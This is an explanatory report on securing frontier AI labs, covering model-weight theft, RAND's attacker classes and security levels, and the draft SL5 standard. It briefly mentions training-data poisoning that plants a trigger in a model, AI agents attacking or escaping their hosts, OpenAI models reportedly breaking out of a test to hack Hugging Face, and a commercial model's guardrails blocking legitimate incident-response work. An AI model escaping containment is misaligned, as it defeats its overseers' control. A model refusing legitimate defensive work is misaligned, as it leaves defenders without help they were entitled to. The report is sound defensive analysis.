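# Information security at AI laboratories and the shortage of staff to provide it

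## What a frontier AI developer has to protect, and from whom

Information security is the work of keeping unauthorized people out of data and computer systems, and of keeping those systems in the state their owner wants. A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. People in the field also call these companies laboratories. They have more at stake than most companies because their most valuable product is a set of numbers that fits on a few hard drives. Criminals, competitors and foreign governments all have reasons to want what these companies hold.

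### Model weights

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training runs very large amounts of data through the network and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a long list of numbers that becomes a working model once someone loads it onto suitable machines.

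What a frontier AI developer has to protect is stored in files, like any other data. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND on which several later ones build, put the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes. It also gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Such figures can leave out much of the spending. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported $5.6 million of computing for the final training run of one model. That figure excluded all earlier experiments, and outside analysts put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of all the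 research behind a current frontier model in the billions.

A thief who copies the file pays none of this. According to RAND, the thief would need only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network before training. RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and a competent engineer might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original stays in place, and cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

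Some developers give the file away. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file and lets customers send requests to the model over the internet, through an application programming interface (API). Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that access is a spectrum, from models that never leave the company to full releases of weights, data and code. The dividing line is whether the public can download the weights. Once it can, the developer can no longer control the model by updating its filters, cutting off a customer, watching how people use it or switching it off. Guarding the company's own copy of the weights also becomes pointless, so a company that publishes them has to protect them only until release day, though it still has to protect everything else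 on its premises.

### The other assets

The most important of the other assets is research knowledge, meaning the methods, code and experimental results that let someone train a comparable model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its core "algorithmic insights" and include techniques for training a model, refining it afterwards and running it cheaply. Some of these take tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences, which is why the experts they consulted worried about overheard phone calls and conversations at parties. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method doesn't immediately give the thief a working model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

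Training data and source code also need protection, although developers often have less exclusive control over the data because they collect it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers.

A developer also has to protect the contracts, medical questions and unreleased software that customers paste into its models, because its machines process them. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, RAND's design study for buildings that house running models, lists this "inference data" with weights and algorithms as something to keep confidential and unaltered. A client may also use one model for customer service, software development and data analysis at the same time, and Gekker and colleagues warn that a failure in that model can spread through the whole organisation.

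Credentials are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that prove a user's identity to a computer system. They have little value in themselves, but they give access to everything else the developer has to protect. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even amateurs can use credentials a careless employee has left exposed.

Finally, a developer has to protect the systems on which its models train and run: the computing clusters, the software that manages them, and the outside suppliers of both. A secret file is safest on a machine with no connection to anything, but a commercial developer earns money by having its model answer customers over the internet all day. RAND treats this need for constant availability as a basic constraint on how far a developer can isolate its weights. It helps that customers and most staff need the model's answers but rarely the file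 itself.

### Theft, intrusion and sabotage

Theft, intrusion and sabotage are different harms, though news reports tend to call any of them a "hack". Theft means that data leaves with someone who should not have it; security staff call this transfer exfiltration. Intrusion means that an outsider gets into a system, whether or not any data leaves. Sabotage means that someone damages, alters or disables a system or the data in it. The US National Research Council's *On the Nature of Cybersecurity* (2014) lists the misappropriation of intellectual property, espionage, the disruption of services and physical destruction separately. *Validating Computer Security Methods* (2017) likewise separates espionage, which aims to capture an opponent's data, from sabotage, such as attacks on power grids.

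Theft, intrusion and sabotage can each happen without the others. A researcher who is authorized to open a file and passes it to a competitor commits theft without intrusion. An intruder may read internal messages for years without taking anything that anyone would miss. A saboteur who doesn't want a copy of a model could still corrupt its training data so that it fails in ways its owner does not expect. One harm can also enable another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe attackers who might poison training data so that the finished model reveals research secrets when it meets a certain trigger.

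Limiting how much data can leave a building slows theft but doesn't stop someone from sabotaging a model inside it. RAND's two main studies, one on model weights and one on research knowledge, deal with the loss of secrets and mention sabotage only in passing, so a laboratory that did everything they describe could still be vulnerable to sabotage.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by "operational capacity" (OC) and pairs each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5) meant to probably stop it. The figures below are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

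| Class | People and time | Budget | Plain example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist trying one known trick on many companies |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | A lone professional hacker looking for an easy target |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | $1 million | A well-known criminal hacking group |
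| OC4 | 100 people from several trades, one year, with a state's resources behind them | $10 million | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of published knowledge, several years | $1 billion | One of the handful of operations a leading state cares about most |

The classes describe operations, so one attacker can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, but reserve OC5 operations for their few top priorities. A developer's risk of facing an OC5 operation therefore depends on how high a priority it is for such a state, and there is reason to think it is a fairly high one. Gekker and colleagues report that the US intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment named AI as a priority target for foreign services, and that the experts they interviewed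 consistently said states were already targeting American AI.

The OC3 row is unusual in grouping a criminal gang with a disgruntled senior researcher, who already has access and needs no hacking skill. RAND groups them because a solid defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. This helps with budgeting but less with hiring, since the people who keep gangs out and the people who spot a troubled colleague come from different professions. A single scale always loses some distinctions like this. Zhang, who writes about people who might misuse published models, instead keeps six attributes of an attacker separate, including money, technical skill and patience.

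These numbers come from expert judgement, not a count of real attacks. RAND interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff at frontier companies and six government specialists, and found that they agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5. If anything, the numbers understate the threat from the most capable attackers. Several of the national security experts said that the public never hears of the vast majority of the major state operations they know about. A state that has already built its tools also pays much less for its next operation than the full development cost suggests.

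The scale's five classes cover only human attackers. Gekker and colleagues want developers to also plan for the possibility that an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself using software tools, attacks the systems that host it.

### What the security staff do

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights, in nine categories. They include ordinary break-ins over a network, planted devices, tampering by suppliers, bribery and blackmail. Strong protection against one category does not protect against the others. No single specialist knows all nine categories, and the security work at a laboratory falls into roughly seven job families.

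Infrastructure security engineers design the systems on which models train and run. They decide which people and programs can reach which machines, how to separate networks, and how staff can use a model without being able to read its weights. Detection and response staff watch those systems for intruders. When they find one, they work out how far the intruder got, close the entry point and repair the damage. Product security engineers search the products the company sells, such as a chat application or an API, for flaws that would let an outsider run code on the company's machines or let one customer see another's data.

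A fourth group tests its employer's defences by attacking them. Penetration testers look for ways into a particular system, while a "red team" imitates an adversary's whole attack, from the first deceptive email to the simulated theft, often without warning the defenders. Physical security staff protect offices, data centres and travelling employees. Insider-risk staff deal with people who have legitimate access and might misuse it, by choice, under pressure or because they joined for that purpose. Their work includes vetting, which means checking a person's identity, history and ties. Compliance staff turn laws, contracts and the company's own promises into rules that people can follow, and collect the evidence auditors will ask for.

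Little in this list is specific to AI. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices, and that layered defences, internal reviews, penetration testing, access controls and constant monitoring are basic to all cybersecurity. If he is right, banks, cloud companies and government agencies already have people with most of the skills a laboratory needs. Gekker and colleagues would also build on existing practice, but they think it is not enough by itself to deal fully with the new threats. Both sides have a stake in the question. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and three of the Gekker group work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to laboratories.

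### Three things called "AI security"

People use "AI security" for three different problems. The first is information security in the sense used so far, which covers an employee copying a model's weights onto a private drive. The second is a model's resistance to harmful prompts. If a customer talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, that resistance has failed, although nobody has broken into anything and the company has lost no data. The third involves no attacker. A model working on a harmless request might delete files that nobody asked it to delete, which is a problem for AI safety research, the study of how to make models behave as their developers intend.

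*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes that safety should cover unintended failures and security should cover deliberate attacks. The distinction is sensible, but usage does not follow it. The same paper notes that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. The distinction also puts theft of model weights and harmful prompts together under security, although they require different specialists.

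The meaning of "AI security" has also changed. Ten years ago, according to Gekker and colleagues, it mostly meant research on inputs that fool an image classifier and on poisoned training data. Their own definition includes the protection of weights, tests of whether models help hackers, security standards, AI tools for defenders and the containment of AI agents that may be hostile. Meserole's testimony had "AI security" in its title and dealt largely with how well models can hack and how to stop them from harming others. A count of "AI security" jobs could include someone who has spent years writing prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules but has never investigated a network intrusion.

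The three overlap in places. RAND's list of routes to a model's weights includes prompts that make the machine hosting the model run an attacker's code, so a harmful prompt can also be a break-in. The list also includes distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's answers and gains part of its ability without access to the weights. Engineers who try to contain an untrustworthy AI agent borrow their methods from information security. They limit what the agent can reach, record what it does, and assume that it may try to get out.

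## Security levels and what each one demands

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, come from *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024). Several AI companies had already promised to strengthen their security as their models became more dangerous. The paper found that these promises did not yet include concrete plans for security measures, so outsiders could not easily tell what a company had committed to do. The levels are meant to give companies and governments a common scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since adapted the scale to research knowledge.

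### How the authors built the scale

RAND started by listing 38 ways someone could steal a model's weights, which it calls attack vectors. It took candidates from published work and its own interviews, then looked for a case in which someone had used each method successfully against a real digital system. A method with no public case could still make the list if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts knew of real cases that remain secret.

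Nevo and colleagues then scored how easily each class of attacker, OC1 to OC5, could carry out each of the 38 attack methods, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Each score estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds, meaning that it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps must follow. Experts gave first estimates, commented on draft scores and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and some answered in words instead of numbers, so the team describes the scores as a rough centre of expert opinion, not a calculated average.

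A defence against an attack is first required at the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1 for that attack. The table applies this rule to six of the 38 attack methods.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defence starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking an employee into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Exploiting a badly configured system | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | SL1 |
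| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Inferring secrets from a machine's power use or radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

RAND's insider-threat programme accordingly begins at SL3, where bribery becomes a realistic threat. At SL4, where the company also has to expect foreign agents among its job applicants, RAND adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. Beyond applying the rule, RAND adjusted its lists of defences over several rounds of consultation, partly so that defences would overlap in case one failed.

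Some attack methods score 1 for every attacker except states. The study gives their number as about a dozen in its summary and eight in its main text, but its score table lists at least nine. A security team that has only dealt with criminals may never have had to plan for these methods.

The scores describe attacks on an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. They help a laboratory decide which attacks to prepare for, but they don't measure how well the same attacks would work against a company with the SL3 or SL4 measures in place. RAND's claim that those measures would probably work therefore rests on the experts' general judgement.

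### From SL1 to SL5

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

SL1 should stop amateurs (OC1). The company restricts access to sensitive files, logs who opens them, updates its software fairly often, requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and gives new employees basic training. Much of this comes with a modern cloud service. RAND advises companies at this level to buy standard security products, because home-made ones are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them.

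SL2 should stop most attempts by a professional looking for an easy target (OC2). The company keeps weights only on servers, never on employees' own machines, and tracks every copy. It also encrypts the weights, guards its data centres and has outsiders look for flaws. These measures are ordinary but hard to apply everywhere, and attackers look for the one account or mailbox that the company forgot. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

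SL3 should stop organised criminals and insiders (OC3). Security staff must now assume that the attacker already has some access or knows of an unpublished software flaw. Employees work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need a second person's approval. The company hires an elite outside team to attack it and gives that team its designs and source code. It also checks its suppliers, including the makers of its air conditioners.

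RAND wants far fewer people to have access to the weights at this level. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, explained why in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). If 50 employees can read the weights and each independently has a 98 percent chance of not leaking them, the chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. With ten employees, it falls to about 18 percent. The 98 percent figure is illustrative, but Nevo thought it generous because he doubted that any chief executive knows 50 people that well.

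SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies (OC4). Such agencies probably hold many unpublished software flaws, so at this level RAND no longer relies on software alone at the most important points. Hardware enforces an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights in a given time. Special chips protect the weights even while the model is running, a technique called confidential computing. The company also vets its investors and gives its security staff authority to refuse compromises that other departments request. SL4 reduces convenience and research speed considerably more than SL3 does.

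SL5 is meant to withstand a leading state's top-priority operations (OC5). Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Nobody works near them unsupervised, and hardware and software come only from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. Executives and staff who handle sensitive material get personal protection. If the isolated system breaks down, engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair it, even if this prolongs the failure.

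RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attacks they are meant for, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those it is meant for. The table shows other differences between the levels.

| Level | Independent layers of defence | Security staff | Outside help and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | None specified | Basic ability to respond to incidents | Cloud providers and commercial security products |
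| SL2 | None specified | Qualified people available at all times | External reviews; rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| SL3 | Two | More people, with experience of skilled intruders who stay in a network for months or years | Elite external attack team; about a year for most of the urgent measures |
| SL4 | Four | More people again, able to find unknown software flaws | Testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies; special hardware and perhaps redesigned data centres |
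| SL5 | Eight | People who actively search for crucial unknown flaws | Probably help from national security agencies; perhaps five years |

The time estimates apply to groups of measures, which match the security levels only roughly. The one-year figure covers most of the eight recommendations that Nevo and colleagues called urgent, such as reducing access and starting an insider programme, and assumes that the company makes them a priority. Most of the eight correspond to SL3. The five-year figure is an example of how long it might take to develop and install the defences needed against the strongest attackers. RAND's overview gives no headcounts for the security team but gives more detail on the experience the team needs.

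The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They argued most about measures likely to slow down research. For example, some insisted that a company could not secure its weights unless it reduced access to a few dozen people at most, while others said this was unnecessary or impossible.

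### The SL5 standard

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that it did not intend its lists as a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first draft of a standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that started in March 2025 under Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the head of the Institute for Security and Technology. The task force had about 40 members that May, according to Thiergart's conference talk *Security* (2025). Its technical group alone later grew to about 100, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators.

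The Task Force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so its first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. A shielded building, for example, can't be put up in six months. Chip makers have to design security features into a processor before they start making it, so a buyer who asks for them once the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation. In 2024, RAND similarly advised companies that need several levels within a few years to start early on the slow measures for the higher levels.

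The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to an existing standard. It adds to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which many high-security organisations already use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends the same approach. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reported that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres.

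A laboratory that followed the draft would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. There, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single building and running only tested, digitally signed programs. Hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave, and staff would carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. The buildings would follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding some of their most sensitive material. Those rules require shielding against the radio signals that computers give off, and forbid windows unless safety codes require them. Only employees in the highest of five trust grades could enter without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

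Some of the necessary equipment does not exist yet. The draft calls for AI chips that can stop their host computer from reading their memory. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial chip makers don't plan for attackers who can physically tamper with the hardware.

The draft protects more than RAND's SL5, which covers only theft of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research, the data that goes into models and the answers they produce, and to prevent tampering and outages as well as theft. They mention the risk that a model might try to sabotage research or copy itself outside the lab, but leave measures specific to that risk for later versions.

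The two documents also assume different businesses. RAND had in mind a company whose model answers customers online, and concluded that existing products could not bring such a service up to SL5. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. Internal work is worth more to that laboratory than selling access, so it can keep its model on an isolated network. This makes SL5 easier to reach, partly because the standard is applied to less of the business. If the company also sold access to the same model, it would need another copy outside the isolated network, which a thief could target instead.

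A laboratory that met every requirement in the draft would still not reach SL5, because the draft leaves most ordinary security measures for later versions. It also leaves large questions open, including whether private background checks can be good enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has doctored, and whether encryption can protect connections between distant sites from a state. If encryption can't, laboratories may be unable to train a model across several sites and still follow the rules.

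The standard and RAND's report drew on some of the same people, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. RAND and the Task Force both thank Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, for contributing. Dan Lahav, one of RAND's co-authors, is chief executive of the security company Irregular, according to Irregular's page on *Securing AI Model Weights*, and two of his colleagues contributed to the standard. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the Task Force says that its contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

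### A list of measures or a claim about outcomes

A company can have every SL3 measure on RAND's list and still fall short of SL3 because of one badly configured server that accepts connections from anyone on the internet. Whether it does depends on what the server holds and what it can reach. If the server holds a forgotten copy of the weights, an amateur might find them, and the company falls short of even SL1 in the respect that matters most. If it holds nothing sensitive and connects to nothing important, an intruder gains very little, and the company may well still be at SL3.

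RAND's list of SL3 measures includes constant penetration testing, automatic enforcement of security settings and frequent comparison of machines with a known good configuration. Any of these ought to catch the mistake, but a company can run a good scanner and forget to point it at one machine. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the scanner exists much more easily than that it covers every machine.

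RAND defines security levels by outcome, so a system is at SL3 if it can probably stop an OC3 attacker. The accompanying list is an estimate of the minimum needed to achieve this, and RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". That caution may be hard to maintain, because governments and customers want something they can check, and a list is much easier to check than an outcome. In the agenda for a July workshop on AI data centre security, NIST (2026) listed a talk by RAND's own Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard".

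A company's claim that it can prevent theft is hard to verify. A theft would disprove the claim, but the absence of a known theft is only weak evidence for it, since according to RAND most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years.

The most direct test is to pay a team to attack the laboratory. An OC3 operation costs up to $1 million, which a large laboratory can afford, but a single failed attack proves little. RAND does not put a number on "likely", so suppose it means that more than 80 percent of attacks fail. If the true rate were exactly 80 percent, 14 attacks in a row would all fail about 4 percent of the time (0.8 to the power of 14). The company would need 14 straight failures to be 95 percent confident that its defences were better than that. Those 14 attacks would cost $14 million for SL3, $140 million for SL4 and $14 billion for SL5 at RAND's upper limits for each class of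 attacker. Testers for SL5 would also need skills years ahead of anything public. The results of real tests would not be fully comparable, because the company repairs what each team finds and the next team attacks a different system.

Full-scale tests are therefore realistic for SL3, doubtful for SL4 and not feasible for SL5. At the top of the scale, assurance has to come from inspections, smaller tests and arguments from the design. This is easier when a design relies on hardware limits than when it relies on employees' loyalty, which cannot be measured in the same way. An inspector can measure a hardware egress limit and calculate how long the weights would take to pass through that connection, without having to guess how clever the thief is.

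Under the draft SL5 standard, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves its secure rooms. Outsiders would then have to take the company's word that it had reached SL5, and the company has a strong incentive to say so.

### Whether any system can withstand a leading state

Some security experts think no precautions can protect a file in daily use against a top-priority operation by a leading state. Machines have to read the file, people have to maintain the machines, and hundreds of suppliers provide the parts. The defenders have to watch all of them for years, because the attackers need only one way in and can spend up to a billion dollars looking for it.

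An attack that Nevo described in the Rodriguez and Harris interview gives this view some support. Starting in 2019, a group believed to work for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in software updates from the company SolarWinds, which about 18,000 organisations installed. The attackers singled out more than 200 of them for closer attention, including the Pentagon, Microsoft and a leading cybersecurity firm, and went undetected for around 14 months. Most of these victims were presumably far below SL5, but isolating a network does not by itself answer the objection, because RAND gave OC5 attackers a score of 4 out of 5 for getting into a network with no outside connection.

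Supporters of SL5 can reply that RAND claims only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations, not all of them. They can add that an attacker who gets into an isolated network must still get several terabytes out through a connection that carries very little data. They could also make the claim more exact by stating a probability and a period, for example that for two years such an operation would have at least an 80 percent chance of failing.

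Two years of protection could be very valuable to a company whose model will be out of date by then, but less so if the worry is misuse. Nevo pointed out that someone who wants to do terrible harm with a stolen model doesn't care whether its owner has since built a better one. Protection for a model that dangerous would have to last until other defences against the harm were ready.

The reply makes SL5 a coherent goal, but it does not show that anyone can reach it. Neither RAND's definition nor the draft standard's gives a probability or a period, so experts who assume different numbers can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether SL5 is possible. Even with agreed numbers, a full-scale test would be impossible, so the answer would still depend on expert judgement, and RAND's experts disagreed most on this question.

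A more practical objection is that companies will find the isolation and supplier rules too burdensome, adopt something weaker and call it SL5. Thiergart's group is trying to find out how burdensome the rules are. According to her profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the group is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. Nevo does not expect companies to reach SL5 alone, and in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* he proposes a national effort to achieve it.

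## Keeping model weights from being stolen

Protecting weights needs a justification, because even SL3 slows researchers down and a national effort to reach SL5 would cost far more. The usual argument has four premises: the weights are enough to run the model, a thief can strip its safeguards, theft costs far less than training, and capable attackers want the weights. All four are broadly right, but the objections to them help show which models deserve the most protection and for how long.

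### Whether the file is worth guarding

A thief who has the weights must still find machines to run them on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on that obstacle when he argues for a ban on selling powerful chips to Chinese AI companies. In remarks in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, he says that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

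However, running a model takes far fewer chips than the tens or hundreds of thousands used in training. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a study of how to protect weights in a chip's memory, used graphics cards with 46 gigabytes of memory each. Twenty-two such cards could hold a one-terabyte file, and a working service would need somewhat more.

A shortage of chips therefore limits how many copies a thief can run at once. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) worries most about an authoritarian government using AI to gain permanent military superiority. Such a government would probably want a great many copies, so the limit matters there. The shortage would hardly affect a group that needs one copy to answer a few hundred questions about a virus.

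The second premise is that a thief can escape the developer's safeguards. Its filters and monitoring do not reach a stolen copy, just as they do not reach a published one. The model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the weights, but a thief can remove it with further training. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy mentions the "likely ease" of doing this, though that is the company's judgement rather than an experimental result.

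Critics can answer that criminals already have unguarded models, since anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it in the same way. If open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, theft gives criminals the same capabilities only a few months sooner. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, many of which have open weights. The Hindustan Times article also cites a Stanford University report that put the gap in performance at 2.7 percent, although that figure is hard to convert into months.

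A lead of several months can still be valuable. If a new model is very good at finding flaws in software, its developer can use the time to help others repair those flaws before attackers have anything as good. A lead helps less against biological threats. In The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Amodei worries that capable models could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defences would take years to build. If he is right, guarding the weights for 6 to 12 months is not enough, because an open model with the same ability would arrive long before the defences did. He proposes requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

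Some people also doubt that wide access to unguarded models does more harm than good. In July 2026, more than two dozen companies signed a letter by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in defence of open-weight models. They could cite an incident from the same month, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. According to The Indian Express, Hugging Face first used a commercial model to respond to the attack, but that model's guardrails blocked the work, so the company switched to a Chinese open-weight model.

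Stealing a model's weights is cheap compared with training the model. RAND puts the cost of a routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency at up to $10 million, about a twentieth of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. Distillation, the training of a new model on another model's answers, may be easier still because it requires no break-in. Amodei says distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

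Amodei's reasoning is sound, although he has a commercial interest because his company sells the answers that distillers collect. A distiller has to pay for a training run and gets only an imitation of the model, while a thief gets the original. A distiller also needs answers from the developer's product, so the developer can close suspicious accounts or withhold a model from outsiders entirely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a case of a withheld model from November 2026. As a commenter under StanislavKrym's post pointed out, companies that make distillation harder also give rivals more reason to steal.

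As for the last premise, American intelligence agencies already describe AI as a priority target for foreign services. A model could be worth spending millions of dollars to steal even if it will be out of date within a year. In the same passage, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, a stolen model that closed a six-month gap would be very valuable, and the thief could use it to help develop the next one.

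Abbey Chaver of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving favours more work on securing weights, but she says better security might increase some risks, including the concentration of power and a pre-emptive strike. A government that cannot steal a rival's model may decide to destroy it.

The argument is strongest for a company's newest model, especially before release, and for abilities that defenders can counter within months. It is weakest for a model that open competitors already match. A laboratory could reasonably relax its protection as a model ages, but it should first consider what a thief might learn from the old weights about how the company builds its models.

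### Few copies and few people who can read them

Every copy of the weights must be guarded, so the simplest defence is to keep only a few copies, all on central servers. This removes the danger from stolen laptops and forgotten backups, but it is inconvenient for researchers, who save many intermediate versions during training and like to experiment on their own copies.

Serving customers makes it even harder to store weights centrally. Jain and colleagues point out that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on chips in other firms' data centres, where the weights stay in memory for long periods while the model answers customers. A developer that keeps its master copy in one building may therefore have working copies in many buildings it doesn't own. Anthropic depends on its partners' staff as well as its own, and says that these partners must apply equivalent controls,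 including role-based access, penetration testing and protection against insiders.

A narrow interface lets people use the weights without reading them. A customer's program sends and receives text. A researcher may need more, so the company can provide software that runs an approved experiment on the server and returns only the measurements. An intruder who takes over that researcher's account can then do only what the software allows.

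A narrow interface to the weights mainly hinders researchers who change the weights or study what happens inside the model, because they often need functions it lacks. Somebody has to build and check each new function, and each one gives an intruder another possible means of attack. The interface also offers little protection against the administrators who maintain the servers it runs on, or against someone who finds a flaw in it.

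Two-party authorisation is meant for people who still need direct access to the weights. In the system Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These controls make one stolen account less likely to expose the weights and leave security staff with fewer sessions to watch.

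This rule works much better when few people have access. Suppose, as in Nevo's example, that each employee independently has a 2 percent chance of being willing to leak the weights, but that a leak takes two of them. Among 50 employees, the chance that at least two are willing is about 26 percent, compared with 64 percent for at least one. Among ten employees, it is under 2 percent, compared with 18 percent. The true risk is lower, because the two willing employees would have to find each other. But the second signature gives no protection if a busy colleague approves every request without reading it.

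This rule makes researchers wait, which is most annoying when something breaks at night. Anthropic applies a similar rule to some code changes and uses its model, Claude, to help review routine changes to less sensitive files. The company says these checks do not significantly slow its engineers.

### Protecting weights while the model runs

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. A company can fairly easily encrypt weights stored on a disk or crossing a network. Protecting them while the model is running is harder, because the chip needs the weights in readable form to calculate with them.

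Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected area of the hardware. Before the developer releases the key, the hardware can send a signed report of the software it is running. If the report matches what the developer expects, the chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area. Jain and colleagues explain that Nvidia's recent chips also encrypt traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips, and that the developer no longer has to trust the cloud company or the software that divides a machine among customers. This protects the weights from a dishonest administrator at the cloud company, for example, but not from a flaw in the developer's own approved program that reveals them.

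According to Jain and colleagues, the weights in a graphics chip's main memory are not encrypted, because decrypting them at every step would slow the model too much. Access rules guard that memory instead, so someone who can physically tamper with the chip might still read it. The largest protected group of Nvidia chips fills one rack. Traffic between racks needs separate encryption, and a single machine without the feature breaks the protection for the whole system.

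Confidential computing also makes each answer about 10 to 20 percent slower, and according to the same study, most models run without it. The protected area that keeps intruders out also makes it harder for engineers to diagnose faults. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among all the priorities for AI security, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth. These rankings show how much the experts want the technology, not how well it works today.

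CloakLM offers weaker protection that needs no special hardware. Software that runs a model normally places the weights in memory in long, unbroken stretches and in a predictable order. Someone who obtains the raw memory can use that order to work out which numbers belong together. CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order, scatters their pieces across the memory, and can reshuffle them periodically. It also sends dummy traffic over the link between the main processor and the graphics chip, which slows copying and hides the real traffic. The model's answers stay the same because the legitimate software can still locate every piece.

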